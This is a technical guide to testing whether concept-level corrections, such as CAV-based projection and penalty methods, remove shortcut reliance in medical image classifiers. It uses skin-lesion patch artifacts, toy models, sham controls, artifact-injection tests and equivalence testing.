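# How to test whether a concept-level shortcut correction worked

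## Shortcuts, concept vectors and the corrections to be tested

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model bases its output on a feature, called a shortcut, that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. A model that relies on a shortcut fails when the correlation changes. An artifact is the concrete thing in the input that carries the shortcut, such as a ruler in a photograph, a watermark, a chest drain in an X-ray or a shift in brightness. Removing every training image with the artifact and retraining the model loses data and takes computing time. Researchers have developed corrections, which are changes to a trained model meant to end its reliance on one named artifact. Many corrections change the network's internal representation of the artifact rather than the images. It is hard to tell whether a correction has worked, because it can hide the artifact's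 effect on a particular test while the model continues to use the artifact.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, calls a correlation in the data a shortcut only when a model uses it. Models often use such correlations because training rewards correct labels however the model reaches them, and the irrelevant feature is often simpler or less noisy than the relevant one.

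### A coloured patch beside a mole

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin-lesion images, which researchers use to train classifiers that separate benign lesions from malignant ones. According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), one group of contributors studying moles in children placed large coloured patches next to the healthy lesions. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found these patches, which some papers call colour charts or band-aids, in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

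They trained VGG16, a standard image-classification network, on a random 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier labels malignant, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it labels benign.

| Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 0.902 | 0.750 |
| Test set without patch images | 0.902 | 0.537 |
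| Benign images with patches | – | 0.999 |
| Malignant images, unaltered | 0.886 | – |
| The same malignant images with a patch inserted | 0.191 | – |

The overall specificity of 0.750 is a weighted average of almost perfect specificity on the 46% of benign images that have a patch and close to 0.5 on the rest. The patch does not explain the whole gap, though. Painting over the patches with artificial skin lowered specificity on those images only to 0.788, so they may have been easier to begin with.

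The last two rows matter more. A malignant lesion with a patch beside it is the dangerous case. The archive contains no such image, so neither does a random split of it, and no score on that split can reveal the error, however large the test set. Nauta and colleagues therefore created such images by pasting patches into 361 malignant test images. The flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class changed when only the artifact was added, was 69.5%.

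Worse, the patch images can inflate the standard scores. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, trained the same kind of network on ISIC images and measured AUC, the probability that a random malignant image receives a higher malignancy score than a random benign one. The AUC was 0.93 on the full test set and 0.87 without the patch images.

A similar problem arises wherever the test data come from the same source as the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that validation and test splits often share the training set's correlations, so scores stay high through model selection. Its remedy starts by sorting images into groups by both label and artifact status. Aligned groups (benign with a patch, malignant without) follow the training correlation, and conflicting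 groups contradict it. In the ISIC data, one conflicting group, benign without a patch, is large and has a specificity of only 0.537, while the other, malignant with a patch, is empty.

Newer models still rely on shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) traces malignancy predictions to the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. *CAMEO* (2026) describes the same problem with rulers, which clinicians use to measure the lesions that worry them.

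### Directions in activation space

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each of its neurons, or units. A layer with m neurons therefore represents each image as a point in m-dimensional space. If the network is split after a chosen layer, the first part turns the image x into activations a, and the second part, called the head, turns a into a prediction.

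A linear probe is a separate classifier that uses those activations to answer a yes-or-no question about the input, such as whether the image contains a patch. It compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Its performance measures decodability, which is how easily the artifact's presence can be read from the activations. It does not measure whether the head uses that information.

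In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected images with and without a concept, trained a linear classifier on the activations at one layer, and took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept activation vector (CAV). The dot product of the CAV and the gradient of a class score gives the rate at which the score changes when the activations are pushed slightly in the CAV's direction. They warned that any two sets of images will yield a CAV, even two random sets, which matters when checking a correction. To guard against this, they refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random images, and kept only concepts whose scores differed consistently from chance.

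There is a second way to estimate the vector. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, reversed the regression. Instead of predicting the concept label t from the activations, they predicted the activations from the label:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

For a yes-or-no label, the pattern-CAV points from the mean activation of images without the concept to the mean activation of images with it. Some related papers call it the signal-CAV. The classifier's weight vector is called the filter-CAV.

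The pattern and the classifier's weight vector can point in different directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a patch raises neuron 1 by one unit without affecting neuron 2, while lesion colour, which varies from image to image, raises both neurons equally. If colour has the same distribution in images with and without patches, its effect averages out and the pattern is (1, 0), which is exactly the patch's effect. A classifier can detect patches perfectly by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1, which cancels the effect of colour. Its weight vector is then (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the patch's actual effect.

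A sensitivity test can therefore miss a model's response to the concept. A head that adds the two neurons responds to the patch, yet its sensitivity along (1, −1) is zero. The test can also show a sensitivity when the model doesn't use the concept. In their own two-dimensional experiment, Pahde and colleagues built a linear model that ignored the concept, and they still measured a sensitivity along the filter-CAV. Its size depended on how they rotated the irrelevant variation.

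The divergence appears in full-sized networks. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, inserted artifacts into images from three datasets, measured the average change in a VGG16's activations, and compared the direction of that change with each CAV. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, exceeded 0.9 for the pattern estimate and stayed below 0.6 for the classifier-based ones. Agreement on single images was lower, partly because some insertions have little effect, such as a black timestamp on a dark background. Heatmaps of where in the image each CAV responds looked equally sensible for every kind of CAV on those three datasets, so a convincing heatmap is weak evidence that the direction is right.

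The filter-CAV separates images with the concept from images without it better than the pattern does, and Pahde and colleagues recommend it for deciding whether a concept is present. The pattern is the more natural choice for a correction, which has to act on what the artifact does to the activations. However, the pattern picks up anything that differs on average between the two sets of images, so Delzer and Bender compute it within a single class. In the ISIC data, that means comparing benign images with patches to benign images without them. Comparing patch images with everything else would mix the features of patches with those of benign images.

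### Four kinds of correction

Projection edits the activations while the model runs. The standard version is Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC, from Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. Let v be the CAV, scaled to length 1, and let z be the mean activation of artifact-free images. Each activation vector a then becomes

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

The number vᵀ(a − z) measures how far a lies from the artifact-free average along v. Subtracting that multiple of v puts every input at the same position along v, whether or not it contains the artifact. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, as well as the part of the activations at right angles to v, where the method assumes the useful signal lies. How much of the artifact is removed depends on v. In the two-neuron example, projecting out (1, 0) removes the patch's shift completely, while projecting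 out the classifier's direction turns a shift of (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), which is 71% as long.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), the method that Dreyer and colleagues proposed, changes the head instead. During a short round of further training it adds a penalty to the usual loss:

(∇f(a) · v)²

Here ∇f(a) is the gradient of the head's output with respect to the activations, so the penalty is the squared sensitivity along the CAV, which training pushes towards zero. The layers up to and including the CAV's layer stay frozen, because otherwise the artifact's direction could drift away from v. A probe at that layer will therefore detect the artifact exactly as well after the correction as before. The penalty can also be restricted to one class, which helps when a feature is an artifact for one label and legitimate evidence for another. Earlier methods, including the one that Rieger and colleagues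 tried on the ISIC patches, penalize the importance of image regions. They need a mask showing where the artifact is, and a brightness shift has no location to mask. The CAV removes the need for a mask, but how well the penalty works then depends on how well v matches the artifact's direction. For example, with (1, −1) as v, the head that adds the two neurons would incur no penalty.

Retraining the last layer on balanced groups needs no CAV. Delzer and Bender include the best-known version, Deep Feature Reweighting, in their comparison. It refits only the final linear layer, using a small set of images in which every combination of label and artifact status is equally common, so that the artifact no longer predicts the label. The earlier layers don't change, so the activations keep any trace of the artifact, but the last layer weights them differently. The method needs a class label and an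 artifact label for every image it uses, and images in every group. It would not work for the ISIC patches, because there are no images of malignant lesions with patches to resample.

The last approach is to retrain on edited data. Nauta and colleagues used an inpainting network, which fills a masked region with plausible pixels, to replace the patches in the training images with artificial skin, and then trained a second classifier on the edited images. This approach keeps the architecture and training recipe the same, and it can change any weight that the recipe leaves trainable. Nauta and colleagues kept the pretrained feature extractor frozen for both classifiers, so they trained only the final classification layers. Editing can also add the artifact instead of removing it. Augmentative ClArC, a method related to P-ClArC, adds the artifact's direction to the activations of training examples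 that lack it and continues training, so that the artifact stops distinguishing the classes. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, another method in Delzer and Bender's comparison, adds generated images to the training set to break the correlation.

### The Reveal to Revise cycle

Someone has to find an artifact before correcting for it, and should check the correction afterwards. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) organizes this work as a cycle of four steps.

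1. Identify the artifact, by searching for outliers among the model's explanations (such as heatmaps of the pixels that mattered) or among the concepts it has learned.
2. Label the images that contain the artifact, fit a CAV to them, and locate the artifact in the pixels.
3. Correct the model.
4. Re-evaluate it, and go round again if the artifact still has influence or another one turns up.

The first step can miss a shortcut. The team found that a model estimating children's bone age from hand X-rays relied on the "L" marker that radiologists place beside the hand. All hands in the dataset are scaled to a similar size, so the marker looks larger next to a younger child's hand. The team discovered this reliance by inspecting the learned concepts, but clustering the heatmaps did not reveal it. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) keep the same four steps and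 automate more of the labelling in the second.

The re-evaluation step tests whether a correction worked. In the 2023 version, it measures accuracy and F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) on the original test set and on a copy with the artifact inserted, as well as the share of the explanation heatmap that falls on the artifact. For real artifacts, the inserted copies and the heatmap scores both depend on masks from step 2, which the team derived from a CAV. Some of the corrections train on the same masks, so an error in step 2 can spoil both the correction and the test meant to detect it. Pahde and colleagues acknowledge in *Navigating Neural Space* that automated evaluation with estimated masks is error-prone.

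## Stating what the correction should achieve and setting the controls

A re-evaluation needs a specific claim to test, because "the correction worked" can mean at least four things, and a different observation would refute each.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| (a) The artifact no longer changes outputs on the inputs tested | Adding or removing the artifact changes outputs on those inputs by more than an agreed margin |
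| (b) The model does not use the artifact on any realistic input | A single realistic input, tested or not, on which the artifact changes the output |
| (c) The activations no longer contain the artifact | A probe that detects the artifact in new images better than chance |
| (d) The model performs well where the artifact's correlation with the label differs | Poor accuracy on data where the correlation is weaker, absent or reversed |

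Claim (a) concerns a finite list of images, so running the model on them settles it. Claim (b) also covers patches in colours, sizes and positions that nobody has tried. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave claim (b) a formal definition. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been with the artifact's status set to z and everything else unchanged. A model f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every z and z′, ignoring inputs that have zero probability. Ordinary data cannot confirm this, because an archive never holds the same photograph both with and without the patch. It can only be used to test a consequence of invariance. Where the label causes the image, as a disease causes its appearance, an invariant model's outputs must be independent of the artifact among cases with the same label. Veitch and colleagues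 show that this condition is necessary but not sufficient.

A correction can bring a model much closer to claim (d) while claim (c) remains false. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks on data in which the label agreed with an irrelevant feature in 95% of cases. One task was to sort handwritten digits into low and high, with stroke thickness as the irrelevant feature. Oversampling the rare combinations of label and thickness raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.97 on a test set with the correlation reversed. But a simple classifier could still read stroke thickness from the part of the representation that served the main task, with 84% accuracy, compared with 80% before the correction.

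### Which claim a deployment decision needs

A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs (d) to hold for the patients it will see, because (d) is the only one of the four claims about wrong diagnoses. For example, a model that calls every lesion benign fully satisfies (a) and (b) but misses every malignant lesion.

Testers can measure (d) only for the changes they have data on, and the correlation may change again when a clinic buys a new camera. Claim (b) is the reason to expect good performance to last. Veitch and colleagues prove a version of this for data in which the label causes the image: the invariant model with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution is also the best invariant model on any other distribution with the same causal structure and label frequencies. Hospitals often differ in how common a disease is, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to them. Still,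 a deployment decision should rest on (d), backed by evidence for (a) on inputs varied enough to make (b) plausible.

Claim (c) is stronger than deployment requires. If a layer held no trace of the artifact, later layers could not use it, but a model can also retain the trace without using it. RR-ClArC, which freezes the layers up to the CAV, is not designed to achieve (c). Erasure matters more if someone will later retrain the head on data that still has the correlation, because the head could then learn to use the artifact again.

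Claim (d) also has to name the change in the data. Müller and Berens trained a chest X-ray model to detect fluid around the lungs, with patient sex as the irrelevant feature. The uncorrected model's AUC was 0.79 on the archive's own test images, 0.79 when the correlation between sex and fluid was removed, and 0.46, worse than guessing, when it was reversed. Many public benchmarks for performance on shifted data wouldn't expose such a failure. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audits the leading ones and concludes that most contain no harmful shift in a spurious correlation. Pooling results across a shifted test set can also hide the failure. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets, some larger than half of the shifted test set, in which models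 with higher accuracy on unshifted data did worse.

### A toy model

A model with one signal and one artifact makes the differences exact. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often. The true signal x is normally distributed with mean y and variance 1. The artifact a is +1 or −1 and agrees with y in 95% of cases. The model computes the score

2x + w·a

and predicts the sign of the result. Its reliance on the artifact, meaning how far the output changes because of the artifact with everything else fixed, depends on w.

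Accuracy is Φ(1 + w/2) in the aligned groups and Φ(1 − w/2) in the conflicting groups, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Reversing the artifact shifts the score by 2w, which changes the prediction whenever x is between −w/2 and w/2.

| w | Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy | Overall accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.4% | 30.9% | 96.0% | 68.5% |
| 1 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 92.1% | 24.2% |
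| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0% |

Ordinary test accuracy falls by almost 12 points as the correction succeeds. In log-odds, the evidence about the label is exactly 2x from x and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 times a from the artifact. A weight of 3 on the artifact is therefore almost the best possible for the training distribution, so any correction must lower accuracy there. The uncorrected model is more accurate than the corrected one wherever the artifact agrees with the label in more than about 78% of cases.

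*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) discusses three reasons why ordinary accuracy can fall after a shortcut is removed. The true signal may be noisy, or the removal may corrupt features that the task needs. In models with more parameters than training examples, accuracy can fall even without either problem, depending on which solution training favours. A drop in ordinary accuracy can therefore occur whether the correction succeeded cleanly or did serious damage.

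A correction can also overshoot. With w = −1, the model treats the artifact as evidence against the label it was correlated with. On data with the correlation reversed, this model scores 92.1%, while the properly corrected model (w = 0) scores 84.1%, so a test on reversed data alone would favor the overcorrected model. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a paper on models that learn people's preferences between answers, guards against this by evaluating on three distributions, with the misleading attributes aligned, uninformative and reversed. In the toy model, when the artifact agrees with the label half the time, w = 1 and w = −1 both score 81.2%, which is lower than the score for w = 0.

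On its own, the size of the score change is a poor measure of reliance. The scores 6x + 3a and 2x + a always have the same sign, so their accuracies and flip rates are identical, but reversing the artifact moves the first by 6 points and the second by only 2. The score 2x + 3a also moves by 6 points and has a flip rate of 68.5%, compared with 24.2% for the other two. A correction that shrank every weight to a third of its size would cut the score change by two thirds without changing any decisions. Comparing score changes makes sense only after dividing each by the spread of the model's scores.

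In the table, the flip rate equals the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy, because switching an artifact from aligned to conflicting can only turn right answers into wrong ones. In some other models, accuracy can be equal across groups even though predictions rely heavily on the artifact. Suppose the input also contains pure noise u, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is 2x + 2u·a, so the artifact determines whether the noise raises or lowers the score. Accuracy is 76.0% in every group, and the scores satisfy the independence condition of Veitch and colleagues, but reversing the artifact changes 36.5% of predictions.

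### Baselines and sham corrections

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, ran most of the necessary controls on a small scale. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and for part of the training added a faint 4×4-pixel marker to a corner of the automobile images. Before any correction, adding the marker to 9,000 test images from the other classes changed 33.5% of the classifier's predictions. It changed 1.2% of the predictions of a reference model, a copy saved before the marker was introduced.

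Measuring the flip rate before the correction establishes that there is something to correct. Without this baseline, a low flip rate afterwards proves little. The baseline also guards against corrections that create the problem they are meant to solve. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, took text classifiers that did not use a concept and repeatedly projected out the direction that a probe had learned for it. The resulting classifiers either used the concept or lost accuracy. The same mechanism appears in the two-neuron example. The patch initially has no effect on a head that reads only neuron 2, but projecting out the classifier's direction moves half of the patch's shift onto that neuron.

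The reference model sets a realistic target. Adding a marker alters pixels, and a few images lie so close to a decision boundary that any alteration can change their predicted class, so the corrected model should come down to about 1.2%, not to zero. A reference is harder to get for the skin-lesion archive. Dropping every patch image leaves enough to train on, with 10,325 benign images and all the malignant ones, but a model that has never seen a patch may still react to one unpredictably. The reference is also useful for checking whether the correction does harm. When Zhang and colleagues applied their correction to the clean copy, no run lost more than one percentage point of overall accuracy.

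Their correction was a short round of further training with 50 added examples. About half were clean automobiles, and the rest were other objects with the marker and their true labels. The flip rate fell by 23.4 points. They also ran a sham correction (the same procedure without its active part), using the same images and labels but no markers. The sham correction lowered the flip rate by 8.7 points, so over a third of the apparent effect came from further training alone. The real correction left a flip rate of about 10%, roughly eight times the reference, so it weakened the shortcut without removing it.

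For a penalty such as RR-ClArC's, the natural sham is the same further training with the penalty switched off, and Pahde and colleagues include such a model in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. For a projection, the sham replaces the CAV with a random direction. This control goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which removed a property from language models' activations and observed the effect on their output. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that repeated projection failed this control in two of three cases, because removing random directions affected the main task more than removing the target property did. Two more precise removal methods passed.

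One random direction isn't enough for a control. According to *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), random directions differ so much in their effects that comparing against just one can support a false conclusion. With 99 random directions as shams, a correction that is no better than they are has a one-in-a-hundred chance of beating them all.

Random directions can also make the comparison too easy. In a layer of 512 neurons, a random direction carries on average 1/512, or 0.2%, of the variance in the activations. In the five sets of activations reported in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned directions carried 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, while the random ones averaged 0.049% to 0.259%. Deleting so little will rarely change any output, so almost any learned direction would seem to have a special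 effect by comparison. Testers can make a fairer sham by refitting the CAV after shuffling the concept labels. For a pattern-CAV, this yields directions that tend to follow the activations' natural variation. Testers should also check that the sham moves the activations about as far as the real correction does.

### Separate images and separate artifacts

Fitting the CAV, tuning the correction and testing it each need their own images, with no patient appearing in more than one set. Some artifacts, such as particular coloured patches, ruler designs or drain types, should also stay unseen until the final test. If the same few patches are used both to fit the CAV and to test the correction, success supports claim (a) for those patches but is little evidence for claim (b). Zhang and colleagues corrected and tested with one marker in one corner, so their result covers only that marker.

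Someone who chooses the strength of a correction by ordinary validation accuracy will prefer w = 3, which is no correction at all, because it scores 96.0% while w = 0 scores 84.1%. The tuning data therefore have to include conflicting cases, either natural or made by inserting artifacts, and those cases can't be reused for the test. Zhang and colleagues disclose such reuse in their check for harm, which used a test suite that had helped choose settings in an earlier version of the protocol.

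### How small an effect counts as none

Neural networks trained on the same data with different random seeds differ, sometimes by a lot. Müller and Berens's uncorrected model had a mean AUC of 0.74 on reversed data, with a standard deviation of 0.15, across five training splits of retinal scans. Anyone claiming that a correction method works therefore has to repeat the whole procedure, including training and the CAV fit, over several seeds.

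Finding no significant difference between the corrected and reference models doesn't show that the correction worked, although this is the usual criterion. A small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) sets out the alternative. Before the experiment, the tester chooses a margin δ and treats any smaller difference as unimportant in practice. The starting assumption is that the true difference is at least δ in either direction. At the 5% level, the tester rejects this assumption exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

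For an 80% chance of certifying two methods that really are equal, the number of runs per method is roughly

n ≈ 17 (τ/δ)²

where τ is the standard deviation between runs. Knopov and Shvai applied this to an earlier experiment with two runs per method, a difference in AUC below 0.006 and a margin of 0.01. With τ about 0.008, the formula gives 11 runs, and a small-sample refinement raises this to 12. Two runs had about a 3% chance of certifying equivalence. Halving the margin would quadruple the cost. The estimate of τ is itself shaky when it comes from a handful of runs: in this case the 95% range for the required number ran from 4 to 3,542. They advise against relying on the formula below five runs per method.

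The margin should depend on the consequences of an error. In the toy model, a residual flip rate of 1% corresponds to w of about 0.04 and lowers accuracy in the conflicting groups by half a percentage point. A clinic could weigh that loss against the number of malignant lesions it sees. A one-sided test is enough for a flip rate, because only an excess over the reference matters. A signed score change needs both an upper and a lower limit, because a correction that overshoots would pass a one-sided test.

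Testing on more images doesn't make up for too few training runs. In simulations where the runs differed strongly, Knopov and Shvai found that nominal 95% intervals computed by resampling only the images contained the true difference between methods about 53% of the time. Such intervals are suited only to comparing two particular trained models. A hospital installs one particular model, so it needs a large and varied test of those exact weights, even if the method has succeeded over many seeds.

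## Adding the artifact to test images

The most direct test of claim (a) is to add the artifact to images that lack it and see whether the model's outputs change. Each edited image keeps its original label and is compared with its unedited version, so any difference between the two outputs comes from the insertion. Adding the artifact also creates cases that an archive lacks, such as malignant lesions with a coloured patch beside them.

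### Building the injected set

1. Choose clean test images from every class, and check that they really are clean. Artifact labels are often incomplete. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues ranked images by how far their activations lay along an artifact's CAV. Near the top of the supposedly clean images they found rulers and pacemakers that the annotators had missed.
2. Collect specimens of the artifact from images that played no part in the correction, in as many designs as the archive offers.
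3. Cut the specimens out, by hand or with a CAV.
4. Paste one specimen into each clean image, at a size and position where real ones occur. Do this before resizing the image for the network, so that the specimen loses as much detail as everything around it.
5. Check that the label still holds. Someone qualified to make the diagnosis should look at a sample of the injected images without seeing the originals.
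6. Make a third version of each image with a placebo, which is a neutral object of the same size in the same place. For a coloured patch, this could be an oval of skin from another photograph.
7. Run the model on all three versions and keep the raw scores as well as the predicted classes. Do the same with the uncorrected model, the sham-corrected model and, if there is one, the reference model.

Cutting artifacts out of images by hand is slow but accurate. The automatic alternative takes the dot product of the CAV and an image's activations at a chosen layer, which measures how strongly the artifact registers there. A heatmap method traces this number back to the pixels responsible for it, and a threshold turns the heatmap into a mask. Pahde and colleagues compared such masks with the true outlines of artifacts they had inserted. They divided the area shared by mask and outline by the total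 area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. With the best layer of a ResNet50, a standard image-classification network, the masks scored 0.68 for a timestamp but only 0.16 for a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, where the heatmap picked out only the circle's rim. Automatic cut-outs therefore need checking before they are pasted into test images. A brightness shift has no outline, so testers apply it to the whole image.

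### Scoring the pairs

Let x be a clean image and x⁺ the same image with the artifact. Let s be the model's log-odds for the class that the artifact favours, which is "benign" for the patches.

| Score | Definition | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and injected accuracy | Share of correct answers on each version of the test set | Comparing corrections and noticing damage on clean images |
| Flip rate by class | Share of a class's images whose predicted class changes | Measuring the effect on decisions, and finding the patients affected |
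| Scaled score change | Mean of s(x⁺) − s(x), divided by the gap between the classes' mean s on clean images | Detecting an influence too weak to change decisions |
| Induced error | Among images classified correctly before insertion, the share classified wrongly after it | Estimating how many correct diagnoses the artifact would spoil |

Accuracy alone can miss a strong effect, because an artifact can correct some predictions while making others wrong. Suppose a model correctly classifies 70 of 100 malignant images and 90 of 100 benign ones, and an artifact pushes its predictions towards "malignant". If adding the artifact corrects the predictions for 25 malignant images and makes those for 25 benign images wrong, accuracy stays at 80%, although a quarter of the predictions changed. Measuring how many predictions flip in each class, and in which direction, reveals the effect.

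The same thing can happen when a model predicts many conditions at once. Pahde and colleagues trained a network to detect 23 conditions from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. In half of the training records with an enlarged left ventricle, they replaced the first second of one channel with a constant signal. Adding that signal to every test record lowered accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.94, but it raised the false-positive rate for an enlarged left ventricle (the share of people without the condition who are predicted to have it) from 0.00 to 0.43. Accuracy probably fell so little because it is averaged over all 23 conditions, so a change of 0.43 in one condition shifts the average by only about 0.02. Two of their corrections, RR-ClArC and P-ClArC, both restored accuracy to 0.96 but left false-positive rates of 0.09 and 0.02, respectively.

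Even total reliance on the artifact doesn't bring injected accuracy down to zero, because the model is still right about images in the class the artifact favours. The floor is roughly that class's share of the test set. A third kind of network, a vision transformer, learned to associate brighter chest X-rays with an enlarged heart. When the team brightened every test image, the transformer wrongly predicted an enlarged heart in 97% of the patients without one, but its accuracy was still 0.25 because it was right about the patients who did have one.

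The scaled score change does not depend on the score's units. In the toy model with score 2x + w·a, switching the artifact from −1 to +1 moves the score by 2w, and the gap between the classes is 4 when the artifact stays fixed. Dividing the first by the second gives a scaled change of w/2: 1.5 for w = 3, 0.5 for w = 1, and −0.5 for the overcorrected model with w = −1. The scores 6x + 3a and 2x + a differ only in scale, so both get 0.5. The gap must be measured on images with the same artifact status. In the toy model's training data, the artifact also helps separate the classes, so the gap for w = 3 is 9.4 and the scaled change would be only 0.64.

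Log-odds measure the artifact's effect better than probabilities do. A fall in log-odds from 8 to 4 halves the model's evidence, but lowers the probability only from 99.97% to 98.2%. Large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the mean, so testers should also report the mean absolute change.

Measuring a small flip rate requires a large test set. If none of 361 images flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as 0.8%, because the upper 95% limit after zero events in n trials is about 3/n. This assumes the images are independent. If all 361 carry copies of the same three patches, the result is weak evidence about a fourth patch, and the confidence interval should be computed by resampling patches as well as images.

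### Early patch-insertion studies

Early research on the ISIC patches used existing images. Rieger and colleagues compared their network's scores with and without the patch images, but this comparison couldn't show whether a patch would make the network miss a cancer.

Nauta and colleagues tested that case directly in 2021. They cut patches from benign images, pasted them into all 492 malignant test images, and manually removed the 131 images in which a patch overlapped the lesion. For the remaining 361, they recorded the mean absolute change in predicted probability, the share of images whose malignancy score fell, and the share whose score crossed the decision boundary.

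The flip rate of 69.5% understates the clinical danger because its denominator includes cancers the classifier had already missed. Before insertion, sensitivity was 0.886, so the classifier recognized about 320 of the 361 cancers. After insertion, it recognized about 69. The artifact therefore made it miss about 251 of those 320, an induced error of 78%. These figures are for the uncorrected classifier and are the baseline that a correction has to improve on.

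### The 2025 Reveal to Revise evaluation

Pahde and colleagues used injection to compare several corrections in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. They created three shortcuts by adding an artifact to some of the training images of a single class:

- a black microscope-like circle in 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a set of 25,331 skin-lesion images in eight classes;
- a timestamp in 10% of the disease images in HyperKvasir, a set of 10,662 images of the digestive tract;
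- extra brightness in 10% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart in a subset of CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

For the test, they added the artifact to images of every class. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy on the clean and injected test sets.

| Correction | ISIC2019, circle: clean / injected | HyperKvasir, timestamp: clean / injected | CheXpert, brightness: clean / injected |
|---|---|---|---|
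| Further training only (sham) | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.44 |
| RRR | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.97 / 0.82 | – |
| RR-ClArC | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| P-ClArC | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalizes the model's sensitivity to pixels inside a mask of the artifact, so the team didn't apply it to brightness. Reactive P-ClArC edits the activations only under certain conditions, such as when the CAV detects the artifact.

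Before further training, the models' injected accuracies were 0.28, 0.60 and 0.42, so further training alone, the sham correction, accounts for a gain of two points at most. RR-ClArC gained much more, recovering 48 of the 59 points lost to the circle and nearly all of the loss from the timestamp and the brightness shift.

The results differ by dataset on whether the correction removed the shortcut. With the circle, injected accuracy remained ten points below clean accuracy, so the model still responded to the circle or to the part of the picture it covered. With the timestamp, the difference was one point. This is compatible with removal, but concluding that the shortcut was gone would require checking the flip rates in each class and comparing them with a placebo's.

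The difference between clean and injected accuracy is a poor summary for P-ClArC. On HyperKvasir, its injected accuracy was nine points higher than its clean accuracy because the projection had lowered accuracy on images without a timestamp. The reactive version restored clean accuracy to 0.97 and left injected accuracy at 0.92. A report should give both accuracies, since a small gap can also result from a poor clean score.

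The RRR row uses masks that exactly outline the inserted artifacts, but testers rarely have exact masks for real artifacts. Injected accuracy on the circle was 0.51 with exact masks and 0.43 or 0.44 with masks derived from a CAV.

The corrections ranked differently on other networks. On VGG16, RRR with exact masks had a higher injected accuracy for the circle than RR-ClArC (0.73 versus 0.64). On the vision transformer, RR-ClArC had little effect on injected accuracy, which went from 0.27 to 0.31 for the circle, stayed at 0.42 for the timestamp, and went from 0.25 to 0.31 for brightness. A published success with one architecture therefore doesn't show that the correction will work on the model a hospital intends to use. The evaluation also measured sensitivity along the CAV and heatmap relevance, which don't always rank the corrections in the same order as accuracy.

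### Improved or removed

A recent experiment on the ISIC patches shows that a correction can reduce a shortcut's effect and still be far from removing it. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) trained a vision-language model to propose short descriptions of what an image contains. A second, frozen model scored how well each image matched each description, and a linear classifier made the diagnosis from those scores. On 29,967 ISIC images, the proposed descriptions included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although nobody had told the model about the patches.

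To correct the shortcut, Xiang and colleagues grouped similar descriptions into clusters and selected the ten that best identified the part of the archive with patches. They removed the 6,463 training images that matched those clusters most strongly and retrained the linear classifier. They tested the correction by pasting patches into malignant test images. Among the malignant images that were correctly classified without a patch, adding one changed the classification to benign in 74.9% of cases before the correction and 59.9% after it.

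Adding a patch still reverses 60% of correct cancer diagnoses, down from 75% before the correction, so the shortcut is still there. To show that it is gone, testers would need the patch to reverse about as few diagnoses as a placebo, such as a neutral oval. If the oval reversed 3% and the agreed margin were two points, the upper confidence limit for the patch would have to be below 5%.

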